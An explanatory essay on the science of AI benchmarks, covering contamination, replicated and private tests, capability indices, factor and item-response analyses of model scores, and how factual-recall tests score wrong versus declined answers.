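Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026) describes the computer scientist Moritz Hardt as someone who considers benchmarks "fundamentally broken" but fixable. In a book on benchmarks, Hardt (2025) acknowledges that scores can misrepresent what models can do, especially when compared with human scores. He still thinks benchmarks have driven real progress because, he says, rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do.

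Zhang and colleagues modelled GSM1k on a 2019 experiment in which researchers followed the original procedures to collect new test images for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Many image-recognition programs scored lower on the new images, which the researchers concluded were slightly harder. So even a careful copy of a test can fail to reproduce its scores. Rankings were much more consistent. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt reports that models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, which uses tiny pictures, as on ImageNet.

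Hardt's group went further and built ImageNot, a collection designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but the number of images and categories. People had carefully curated ImageNet, whereas a program picked ImageNot's images from the web by their captions alone, which left many mislabelled. The researchers trained the well-known model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

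The formula for the drop shows why a ranking can hold even when scores fall. If a new test lowers every model's score by the same d points, the differences between models stay the same. But the gain from exposure, c, varies from model to model and can reverse the order. In the ImageNot experiment, every design was trained on the same images, so none was better prepared. Language models train on different collections of web text, and Hardt accepts that this threatens their rankings, because a worse model may score higher if its training prepared it better for the test. His remedy is the adjustment that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied to MMLU, which gives every model the same preparation before the test.

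Without that adjustment, web-trained models mostly kept their MMLU ranking on MMLU-CF. Of the 28 possible pairs among the eight models in the table, 22 kept their order and six reversed it. But no model that scored below 75% on MMLU overtook one above 80%. A large lead on MMLU was therefore good evidence of a lead on new questions, but a lead of two or three points was weak evidence.

Rankings agree less when the tests are quite different. *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* (2026) reports an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 for 61 language models on 24 benchmarks, so two benchmarks on average put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in ability, since one model can be better at mathematics and another at history.

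Ranking models by their average rank across several tests creates a further problem, because adding a weak model can change the order of the strong ones. Suppose model A beats model B on one test and B beats A on another, so their average ranks are equal. If a weak model is added and comes last on the first test but between B and A on the second, A drops to third on the second test and falls behind B overall, although neither model's answers have changed. Averaging scores instead, as MMLU does across its questions, avoids this problem.

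A hospital could not learn how much a model knows from its ranking, even if the ranking were perfectly stable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* distinguishes relative scores, which give a direction, from absolute scores, which give a level. A developer needs only relative scores to check whether the latest version is an improvement, but someone deciding whether a model is good enough to use needs absolute scores, which replicate badly.

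### Fifty unpublished physics problems

Models can score well on new questions. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers, as far as they know, nobody had made public. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that the old answer gave no clue to the new one. One problem is based on a paper about a black hole model in five-dimensional spacetime but requires the four-dimensional version. The solver has to recognise the setting from a terse description, adapt the equations and solve them numerically. Solving the problem took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

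The researchers tested agents, which are models equipped with tools such as a programming environment. Each agent attempted the problems once with web search and once without:

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 per problem. It missed one problem, which depends partly on wordplay and which no other agent solved either. The researchers first thought it had failed several more, but when the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

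Leaked answers are a poor explanation for this result. Some contributors had used AI tools on their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that some answers reached a developer. But a model that had memorised a contributor's faulty solution would have repeated the error. The organisers also kept problems that models could solve, which makes the score a fairer estimate of how often the model can do such calculations. The estimate is still rough because there were only 50 problems, with one attempt at each, and a 95% interval for 49 out of 50 runs from about 89% to nearly 100%.

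The runs without web search test knowledge as well as calculation, because many problems depend on formulas from specialist papers that the agents didn't receive. Astra and Opus still solved 46 problems in these runs. Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, which is different from memorising the test problems. As recently as February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues had found in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that the best models were of limited use to researchers, based on 57 problems that were also absent from public collections.

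TheoPhysEval provides much less evidence about breadth. A model could solve all 50 problems and still know little about law or Nigerian history. The benchmark also doesn't cover everything a physicist does, since contributors had already chosen the questions and made them precise. Chandra and colleagues published the problems with the paper, so later models may train on them.

### Keeping a test fresh

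One way to avoid testing a model on questions it has trained on is to keep replacing the questions. Zhao and colleagues mention LiveCodeBench, which collects new problems from programming contests, and LiveBench, which draws on recent competitions, papers and news. A contest problem written after a model finished training works well as a test, because solving it takes only skills the model could have learned during training.

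Using questions written after a model's training data ends works less well for testing facts. Without web search, a model has no information about who won a later election, so asking about it doesn't test general knowledge. The test-maker can supply a news article, but that turns the question into a reading test. The alternative is to write new questions about old facts, as a replica does, but their recent date doesn't rule out that the model trained on a similar question that has been online for years.

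Changing the questions also makes it harder to follow progress. If the top score rises from 60% to 65% while the questions change, nobody can tell how much the models improved without running the older models on the new questions. Some test-makers replace old questions with ones that current models get wrong. Hardt's group proved that progress under this method can stall after a few rounds.

A private test can use the same questions for longer, but outsiders have to trust its makers. Researchers found the errors in MMLU's answer key because they could read it. Zhao and colleagues compromise by publishing half of MMLU-CF. Before publication, models scored almost the same on both halves, so a later model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. With 10,000 questions in each half, a gap of more than about 1.3 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Zhang and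 colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, which would let others check it once it was no longer needed.

Even a secret test can leak, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Zhang and colleagues assumed that companies don't train on such queries, but held back a few extra problems in case that assumption was wrong.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, each layer calculates two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. The model can then write an answer using these lists and one more list of numbers for the last token, without the words themselves. Training requires the words because the model learns to predict them. A benchmark could therefore publish the numbers in place of the question, with the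 answer in plain text.

The proposal leaves hard problems open. Only the model that produced the numbers can use them directly, so every other model needs a translation. A poor translation lowers the score for reasons unrelated to knowledge. A secure format must also make the words hard to recover from the numbers. In a standard model, the first layer's keys depend only on each token and its position, so anyone with a copy of the model could try every token in the vocabulary until the numbers matched.

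Google DeepMind tried another approach in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test in which the company could not see the questions and the testers could not see the model's parameters. Both sides sent encrypted material to a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer system that no one outside can see into, not even the hardware's owner. Before sending anything, each side could verify which program would run there. OpenMined, the non-profit that supplied the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the model's responses either. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

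The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight model, on safety, not knowledge. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the research institute AVERI used unreleased prompts from a safety test, and decrypted and graded the responses itself. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran separate prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The same arrangement would work for a private knowledge test if the company agreed to take part. It would stop the questions from leaking during the test, but it can't undo an earlier leak or remove close equivalents from the model's training data.

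## What the scores of many models have in common

A private test can show that a model answers new questions of a familiar kind. Researchers compare the results of many models on many tests to find out whether a high score also predicts success on other kinds of questions. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which is the best statistical evidence in the benchmarks' favour.

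Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, reasoning and other areas rank models. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put about 77% of pairs of models in the same order. That is close to the 76% found for 61 models on 24 benchmarks.

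Models that score well on one test tend to score well on unrelated tests too. The simplest explanation is that the tests draw on some ability that the better models have more of. A leaked answer, or a poorly written wrong option that is easy to rule out, raises a model's score only on the test that contains it. If high scores came mostly from such flaws, they would not predict scores on unrelated tests nearly so well.

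### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses this agreement to give each model a single score. It now covers 264 models and combines 59 benchmarks, including MMLU, TriviaQA, SimpleQA Verified (a set of short factual questions), and tests of programming, chess and professional work.

No model has taken all 59, and a plain average would favour models that took the easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, solved this by estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. They assume that

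score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A program searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

Models that took several tests link those tests to each other. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Its capability is then one unit above the first benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the second is two units harder. A model that scores 50% on the second must be two units more capable than one that scores 50% on the first, even if the two models have no test in common. The formula predicts that the stronger model would score 88% on the easier benchmark. Real slopes differ, so the method needs many overlapping results.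 The 2025 paper used 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of its 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

Epoch AI also rescales multiple-choice scores so that blind guessing counts as zero. Where it knows a benchmark's error rate, it rescales again so that the best achievable score counts as 100%. This second correction can be large. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its main part.

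The units are arbitrary, since adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns that a single value means nothing on its own. It treats equal gaps as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of those gaps, like that of gaps in IQ, depends on modelling assumptions. Using a different curve from the one above could stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others while keeping the models in almost the same order.

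To see whether the index predicts anything else, Ho and colleagues compared it with a measure from the evaluation group METR, which estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that time. GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Combining tests seems to cancel out some of the peculiarities of each. (METR's measure has since become one of the index's own inputs, so repeating this check with the current version would be circular.)

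Ho and colleagues say that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a second pattern of this kind across the benchmarks. Models that have it are good at tasks that take many steps and worse at vision and mathematics. The pattern was small enough to be borderline noise.

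### One factor behind twelve benchmarks

The ECI formula assumes a single ability, whereas factor analysis estimates how many abilities are needed to explain the scores. The approach goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people's results on very different mental tests all correlate positively. He proposed that these correlations arise from one general intelligence, which he called g.

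*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 2026. Each entry was a model at one reasoning setting, and 96 entries had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and paid professional work. All 66 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

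Zhu first rescaled the scores on each of the 12 benchmarks to have a variance of 1, making the total variance 12. Zhu then found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This first component had a variance of 9.53, or 79.4% of the total. The second had 0.91, less than the 1.57 that could easily arise from random numbers. The rule Zhu had fixed in advance therefore gave one factor.

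A share of 79.4% sounds like strong new evidence, but it mostly restates the average correlation. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component has a variance of

1 + (K − 1) × r,

which for 12 tests and a correlation of 0.79 is 9.7.

Other analyses give similar shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, though its data come from the same leaderboard as Zhu's. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70% and allows for two smaller factors. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, including MMLU, and notes that the usual figure for people is 40% to 60%.

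Predicting scores is a harder test than explaining those already in the table. Zhu predicted scores on each of the four benchmarks of professional work and tool use from scores on the other 11 benchmarks. Among models left out of the fitting, release date and scale alone accounted for 46% of the variation, the average of the other 11 scores for 77%, and three factors for 81%. This is difficult to explain if benchmark scores reflect only skill at exams, because spotting the odd option out doesn't help a model operate a computer from the command line. However, the 11 predictors always included the other three work benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well exam scores alone would have predicted scores on the fourth.

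### A formula for single questions

The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one unit. Item response theory, which examiners developed for tests of people, applies nearly the same formula to each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, usually with the average model at 0 and most models between −2 and 2.

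A weak model with an ability of −1 has about a 10% chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 1.5. Here −a(θ − b) is −1.5 × (−1.5), or 2.25, and exp(2.25) is about 9.5, so the chance is 1 / 10.5. For a strong model with an ability of 2, the same calculation gives 90%. If the item's discrimination were only 0.3, the chances would be 39% and 61%, so a right answer would be much weaker evidence of ability, even though the item's difficulty would be the same.

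With four options, even a very weak model has about a 25% chance of answering correctly. A common extension replaces P with 0.25 + 0.75 × P, which raises the weak model's chance on the first item from 10% to 32% and the strong model's from 90% to 93%.

A program estimates each model's ability and each item's difficulty and discrimination from a table of right and wrong answers, with a row for each model and a column for each item. It searches for the values that best explain those answers.

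The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. Truong, Tu and colleagues, in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, fitted it to 183 language models and over 78,000 questions from 22 datasets, then tested it on answers they had held back. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it assigned the right one a higher probability of being right about 83% of the time. Some of that success reflects how hard each question is rather than anything about the individual language model. When all the language models had answered the same questions, their estimated abilities ranked them in the same order as their average scores.

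### An audit of what MMLU rewards

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) applied item response theory to all 14,042 MMLU items, using about 14 million answers from 1,000 open models. They conclude that the total score depends mainly on retrieving facts rather than reasoning, and that it combines two separable abilities. The first conclusion would support using MMLU as a test of knowledge, but their evidence for it is weak.

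The researchers used MMLU's own division between science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and other subjects to approximate the division between reasoning and retrieval, assuming that STEM items need more reasoning. They acknowledge that the match is imperfect. College biology counts as STEM but requires a lot of recall, while formal logic counts as non-STEM even though it requires reasoning. About 78% of MMLU's items are outside STEM, so the total score follows non-STEM performance more closely.

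Paquin and Jain then estimated separate STEM and non-STEM abilities for each model, and the two correlated at 0.965. A second method, which compared scores on equally long halves of the test, gave 0.977. If abilities follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.965, two randomly chosen models would rank in the same order on both about 92% of the time. A few models were less even across subjects. Qwen2-72B, for example, was much stronger in STEM than in other subjects.

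Assuming two abilities instead of one improved predictions of the held-back answers. With 703,696 such answers, chance can't explain the improvement, but it was tiny. On average, the probability assigned to a model's actual answer rose by about 0.035%, for example from 70% to 70.02%. The two abilities are statistically distinguishable but the same for most purposes, which supports reading the total score as a sign of ability across MMLU's subjects.

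The claim about retrieval also relies on nine features of the wording, such as how many names a question contains and how long a chain of reasoning it seems to require. Together they explained 3.57% of the variation in item difficulty. A neural network that read the whole question and its options explained 12.7% of the variation in items it had not seen, while the name of the subject alone explained 13.5%. So neither the features nor the network captures most of what makes an MMLU item hard for these models, which could be obscure facts, difficult reasoning or something else. Under the strictest test, only one feature, the density of names, clearly had a different effect in STEM. Paquin and Jain suggest that names add conditions to a STEM problem and prompt recall in other subjects, which is plausible but explains little about MMLU as a whole.

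The difference between STEM and the other subjects persisted after the researchers removed the items that Gema and colleagues had flagged, so wrong answer keys don't explain it. The flagged items were much harder than the others, with an average difficulty of 1.86 against −0.10, as one would expect if models were losing points for correct answers.

The audit's most practical claim is that choosing a model by its total score is risky for scientific work. Of the 50 models with the best totals, 11 (22%) were not in the top 50 for STEM. To judge that number, the researchers repeated the comparison with other parts of MMLU:

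| Part of MMLU compared with the total | Share of the top 50 that changed |
|---|---|
| The 19 STEM subjects | 22% |
| The same number of items, picked at random | 14.4% |
| Whole subjects, picked at random in blocks of 19 | 22.4% |

Ranking the models on any 19 subjects would have moved about as many of them, so the 22% figure is not evidence that science is a special case. It still matters to a buyer who wants the best science model and looks only at the total. Some of the movement is noise, since seven pairs of duplicate models with almost identical totals differed by a median of three places in STEM, and one pair differed by 23.

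Stronger models lose slightly more accuracy than weak ones as STEM questions require longer reasoning, though the difference at first seemed much larger. The correlation between ability and the effect of length was −0.77, but weak models are already near the 25% floor and have little accuracy left to lose. Simulated models without this tendency produced a correlation of −0.90. A small difference remained when the researchers built the floor into the formula. If an average model and a distinctly stronger one each had a 62.5% chance of answering a question correctly, a typical increase in reasoning length would lower their chances by 5.6 and 7.1 points, respectively.

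The audit still supports the findings that MMLU's total leans towards non-science subjects, that ability differs slightly between science and non-science subjects, and that a minority of models are better at science than their totals suggest. It does not establish that MMLU mainly rewards retrieval. Its 1,000 models include many near-copies and come from only 50 combinations of model family and size. None is a closed commercial model.

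### When a test measures something other than its label

STEM and non-STEM questions are both exam questions, and a more varied set of tests is more likely to reveal separate abilities. *BenchMIRT* (September 2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the developer of Olmo 3, analyzes 100 models on 16 benchmarks with over 34,000 questions. Six of the benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and MATH, test what Ai2 calls general reasoning. The other ten come from Ai2's safety tests, many of which check whether a model refuses harmful requests.

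The method gives each model more than one ability, and each item a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, the formula becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))),

where d reflects the item's difficulty. The researchers didn't tell the program which benchmark was supposed to measure what. It found two main dimensions, which matched safety and general reasoning, and the same two appeared when they repeated the analysis.

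In Ai2's analysis, most benchmarks aligned with their labels, but BBQ aligned much more strongly with general reasoning than with safety. BBQ tests whether models rely on social stereotypes, and researchers usually group it with safety tests. One question involves a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber. A model can get it wrong because it assumes that old people can't use phones, or because it loses track of who did what.

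To see how this can affect a comparison, suppose a BBQ item has a discrimination of 1.5 for reasoning and 0.2 for safety, with d at 0. A model with a reasoning ability of −1 and a safety ability of 1 has a 21% chance of answering correctly. A model with those abilities reversed has a 79% chance. Anyone who went by the benchmark's label would conclude that the second model was less prejudiced, but it did better mainly because it reasons better.

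WMDP tests for dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Ai2 scores it so that a model does better by refusing or failing to supply that knowledge, and models with stronger general reasoning scored lower. A low score on Ai2's version can therefore mean that a model knows more. Ai2 says such results don't necessarily mean a benchmark is flawed, since one score can combine several signals.

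The analysis does not settle whether general knowledge is separate from reasoning. MMLU-Pro and GPQA require many facts and MATH requires few, yet Ai2 places all three under general reasoning, a name people chose after seeing which tests were grouped together. Ten of the 16 benchmarks test safety, so the largest division was likely to be between safety and everything else. An analysis with ten tests of factual recall and six of mathematics might have separated knowledge from reasoning.

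### Other sources of a common factor

Scores on different benchmarks may rise together partly because language models differ in size and release date, much as children differ in age. Among children aged five to fifteen, vocabulary, running speed and shoe size all increase with age, so they are correlated. That doesn't mean a child with big feet knows more words than a classmate.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) examined 19 tasks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. One factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. Adjusting the scores for size lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's newer data, where most model sizes were unpublished, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor.

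A rough calculation shows how much a shared trend can contribute. If two benchmarks each correlate with release date at 0.7, the date alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, between them. If their actual correlation is 0.79, the correlation among models of the same age is

(0.79 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.59.

That is weaker but still substantial. Krakauer likewise found that the first component's share fell from 90% to 77% after he removed the time trend. In Zhu's analysis, the leading factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the drop is too uncertain to rule out no change.

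Zhu points out that removing the trend also removes real progress. Larger and newer models may score higher because they know more, so an explanation based on size and date does not necessarily rule out one based on knowledge. Accounting for size and date matters most to someone choosing between two models released in the same month, because a correlation that comes largely from comparing 2023 models with 2026 models is a poor guide to that choice.

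Test preparation is a more serious alternative explanation for the common factor. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer models had probably been trained on exam-style questions, and such training can raise a model's scores on many benchmarks at once. Factor analysis would count that gain as part of the common factor, because it measures only which scores rise together. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index has this weakness, and sees some evidence that developers of open models optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than others. Exam practice is less likely to explain high scores on professional tasks, but developers can train for those as well.

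Even a factor that reflects real ability may combine many separate abilities. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916 that tests would correlate if each drew on many small, unrelated skills and had some of those skills in common. If every test uses a random share p of a large stock of equally important skills, the expected correlation between two tests is p. Tests that each used 79% of the stock would correlate at 0.79, as Zhu's do, even if no general intelligence contributed to the scores.

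Krakauer raises a similar possibility for language models, which train on overlapping collections of web text. A model trained on more pages will have learned more chemistry, law and history, though each fact is separate. This explanation is compatible with the idea of general knowledge, which is itself a large stock of separate facts. But if it is correct, it limits what the correlation can show, because test scores are then evidence only about the facts the tests draw on and those that models usually learn along with them.

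Correlation also doesn't depend on how high the scores are. Suppose three models score 70%, 80% and 90% on MMLU, and 20%, 30% and 40% on a test of obscure facts. The correlation between the tests is a perfect 1, yet even the best model gets most of the obscure facts wrong.

Facts that no benchmark covers can't affect any of these calculations. Of the 59 benchmarks in the ECI, only a few mainly test factual knowledge, and many of the newer ones test programming or computer use. If two models gave identical answers to every question in all 59, they would have the same ECI, even if only one of them had been trained on decades of Nigerian newspapers.

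## Rare facts, wrong guesses and facts asked in reverse

Some researchers have tested models on obscure facts that most benchmarks leave out. Others have counted wrong answers separately from "I don't know" responses, or asked about familiar facts in reverse.

### Facts that few documents contain

A long-tail fact is one that appears in very few documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of training documents related to that question. They tested models whose training data is public, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", their program counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

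BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when roughly ten documents mentioned both names, and more than 55% when roughly 10,000 did. The other models showed the same pattern on both sets of questions.

The document counts are rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Errors like these usually weaken the measured relationship, so the real one is probably stronger.

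Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare facts because they have seen fewer documents about them, or just because the questions are harder. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text, then trained another without the documents that matched a sample of TriviaQA questions. The second model was much less accurate on questions that had many matching documents in the full collection. Accuracy hardly changed on questions that had few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. So the first model got many of its right answers because it had trained on the matching documents.

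*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made from facts drawn at random from Wikidata, a public database. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact, such as who directed a film or what someone does for a living. The researchers measured how well known each subject was by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least-viewed subjects, which implies about 41% on the other 10,000. GPT-Neo, with 20 billion parameters, got 25% overall and 16% on the least-viewed subjects, which implies about 29% on the rest. GPT-3's lead was therefore about 13 points on the better-known subjects and only 3 on the least-viewed ones. Even the low scores on the least-viewed subjects include some correct guesses, since a model can often infer someone's country from their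 name.

Kandpal and colleagues also found that accuracy on rare facts rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM, to do well on rare facts. The estimate is unreliable because it extends the trend so far, and because later developers also changed the training text and methods. The researchers doubted that more text alone would help much, because the collections they compared covered the same facts in similar proportions.

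### Why exams favour well-documented facts

Textbooks, study sites and encyclopedias all repeat the material that exams cover. Even trivia questions are less obscure than they seem. Kandpal and colleagues found that most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 matching documents, and Mallen and colleagues found that most Natural Questions entries are about well-known subjects. Neither team counted documents for MMLU, but the facts tested in practice exam questions are probably not much rarer.

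Suppose a model knows 90% of well-documented facts and 20% of rare ones. If 95% of a test's questions are about well-documented facts and the rest are about rare ones, the model scores 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 20%, or 86.5%. But if half the facts in an encyclopedia are rare, the model knows only 55% of the encyclopedia. The score is accurate for the facts the test samples but greatly overstates how much of the encyclopedia the model knows.

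One could defend exam questions on the grounds that people mostly ask about well-documented things, so tests should focus on them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a recall test built on this idea, with questions on topics that many users have shown interest in and answers that are all supported by Wikipedia. For someone choosing a general-purpose chatbot, this may be a better sample than random facts from Wikidata. It is much less informative for a specialist, because a doctor is more likely to consult a reference about a rare disease than a common one. Like Humanity's Last Exam, the test contains only questions that proved difficult for models.

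### Right, wrong and declined

Most benchmarks give a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score, zero. Suppose model A answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and gets 40 wrong, while model B answers 50 correctly, gets 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. A has the higher accuracy, 60% to 50%, but if each wrong answer subtracted a point, B would score higher, 40 to 20.

The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer subtracts p points, A scores 60 − 40p and B scores 50 − 10p, so they tie when p is one third. Someone drafting quiz questions, who will check every answer anyway, might prefer A, but a pharmacist probably wouldn't.

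OpenAI's SimpleQA counts the three outcomes separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, which OpenAI designed to be hard enough that GPT-4o and Claude scored below 50%. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google reported wrong answers in SimpleQA's answer key and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They cut the set to 1,000 questions with a better balance of topics. One is how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride, a college basketball team, in the 2017–18 season (the answer is 25).

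Both versions report a score called F1. If r, w and d are the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers, it works out to

F1 = 2r / (2r + 2w + d).

A wrong answer adds twice as much to the denominator as a declined one. This gives A 60% and B 62.5%, a much smaller lead for B than under right minus wrong. F1 also still rewards guesses that are unlikely to be right. Answering a question instead of declining it adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2q to the numerator, where q is the chance of being right, so guessing raises the expected score whenever q is more than half the current F1. For a model with an F1 of 56%, a guess with a 30% chance of being right raises the expected score.

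Haas and colleagues tested models in September 2025 without web search. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives the last column:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F1 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6% | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 51.9% | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9% | −28.2 |
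| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6% | −5.8 |

Claude Opus 4's accuracy was 19.2%, far below GPT-4o's. But when the models answered, Opus was right 54% of the time, about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-4o was right about 35% of the time. Opus might also have answered some of the questions it declined correctly if it had tried, so its accuracy probably understates what it knew.

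The figures for right answers probably all understate how many facts of this kind the models knew. When choosing between similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that three earlier models had all got wrong, and they finally dropped questions that all the leading models could answer. PopQA uses a random sample, so it is better suited to estimating what share of facts a model knows.

Giving models search tools raised their scores on SimpleQA Verified to nearly 100%. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for measuring what a model can recall unaided. A chatbot's failure to recall a basketball player's statistics hardly matters to its user if it can search the web. Mallen and colleagues had earlier found that a retrieved Wikipedia passage let a 2.7-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on the least-viewed subjects. But retrieval sometimes hurt large models on well-known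 subjects, because the passage could mislead them.

### Professional facts in 2025 and 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, argue that a model needs knowledge of its own even when it can search, for example to recognise an acronym well enough to look up the right thing. Their test, from Artificial Analysis, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the aim was that only an expert would know the answers. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The prompt tells models that it is better to admit ignorance than to answer wrongly, and the main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones:

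score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

Only three of the 36 models tested in November 2025 scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 answered about 49% of the questions wrong, so it scored roughly -10.

Scores on this test did not closely follow Artificial Analysis' overall index, which at the time included MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Some models with strong index scores, such as MiniMax M2, did poorly, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did well. Models' strengths also varied by subject. Grok 4 Fast was 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. These results complicate the finding that scores on different benchmarks rise together, but part of the mismatch must come from this test's penalty for wrong answers, which the other tests don't have.

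Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 67.2% accuracy, up from the best score of 39% ten months earlier. Accuracy also rises with size among open models. Both results suggest that larger, newer models do learn more obscure facts, which PopQA's results for GPT-3 might not lead one to expect. They don't refute Kandpal and colleagues' forecast, because a fact that only experts know, such as a section number in a widely cited law, can still appear in many documents.

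The same report shows why a rise in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. Fable 5.1's accuracy was 1.8 points higher than that of its predecessor, Fable 5, but its published error rate implies that its share of wrong answers also rose by about 1.8 points. This left its net score level with Fable 5's. The higher accuracy may reflect more knowledge or just more frequent guessing.

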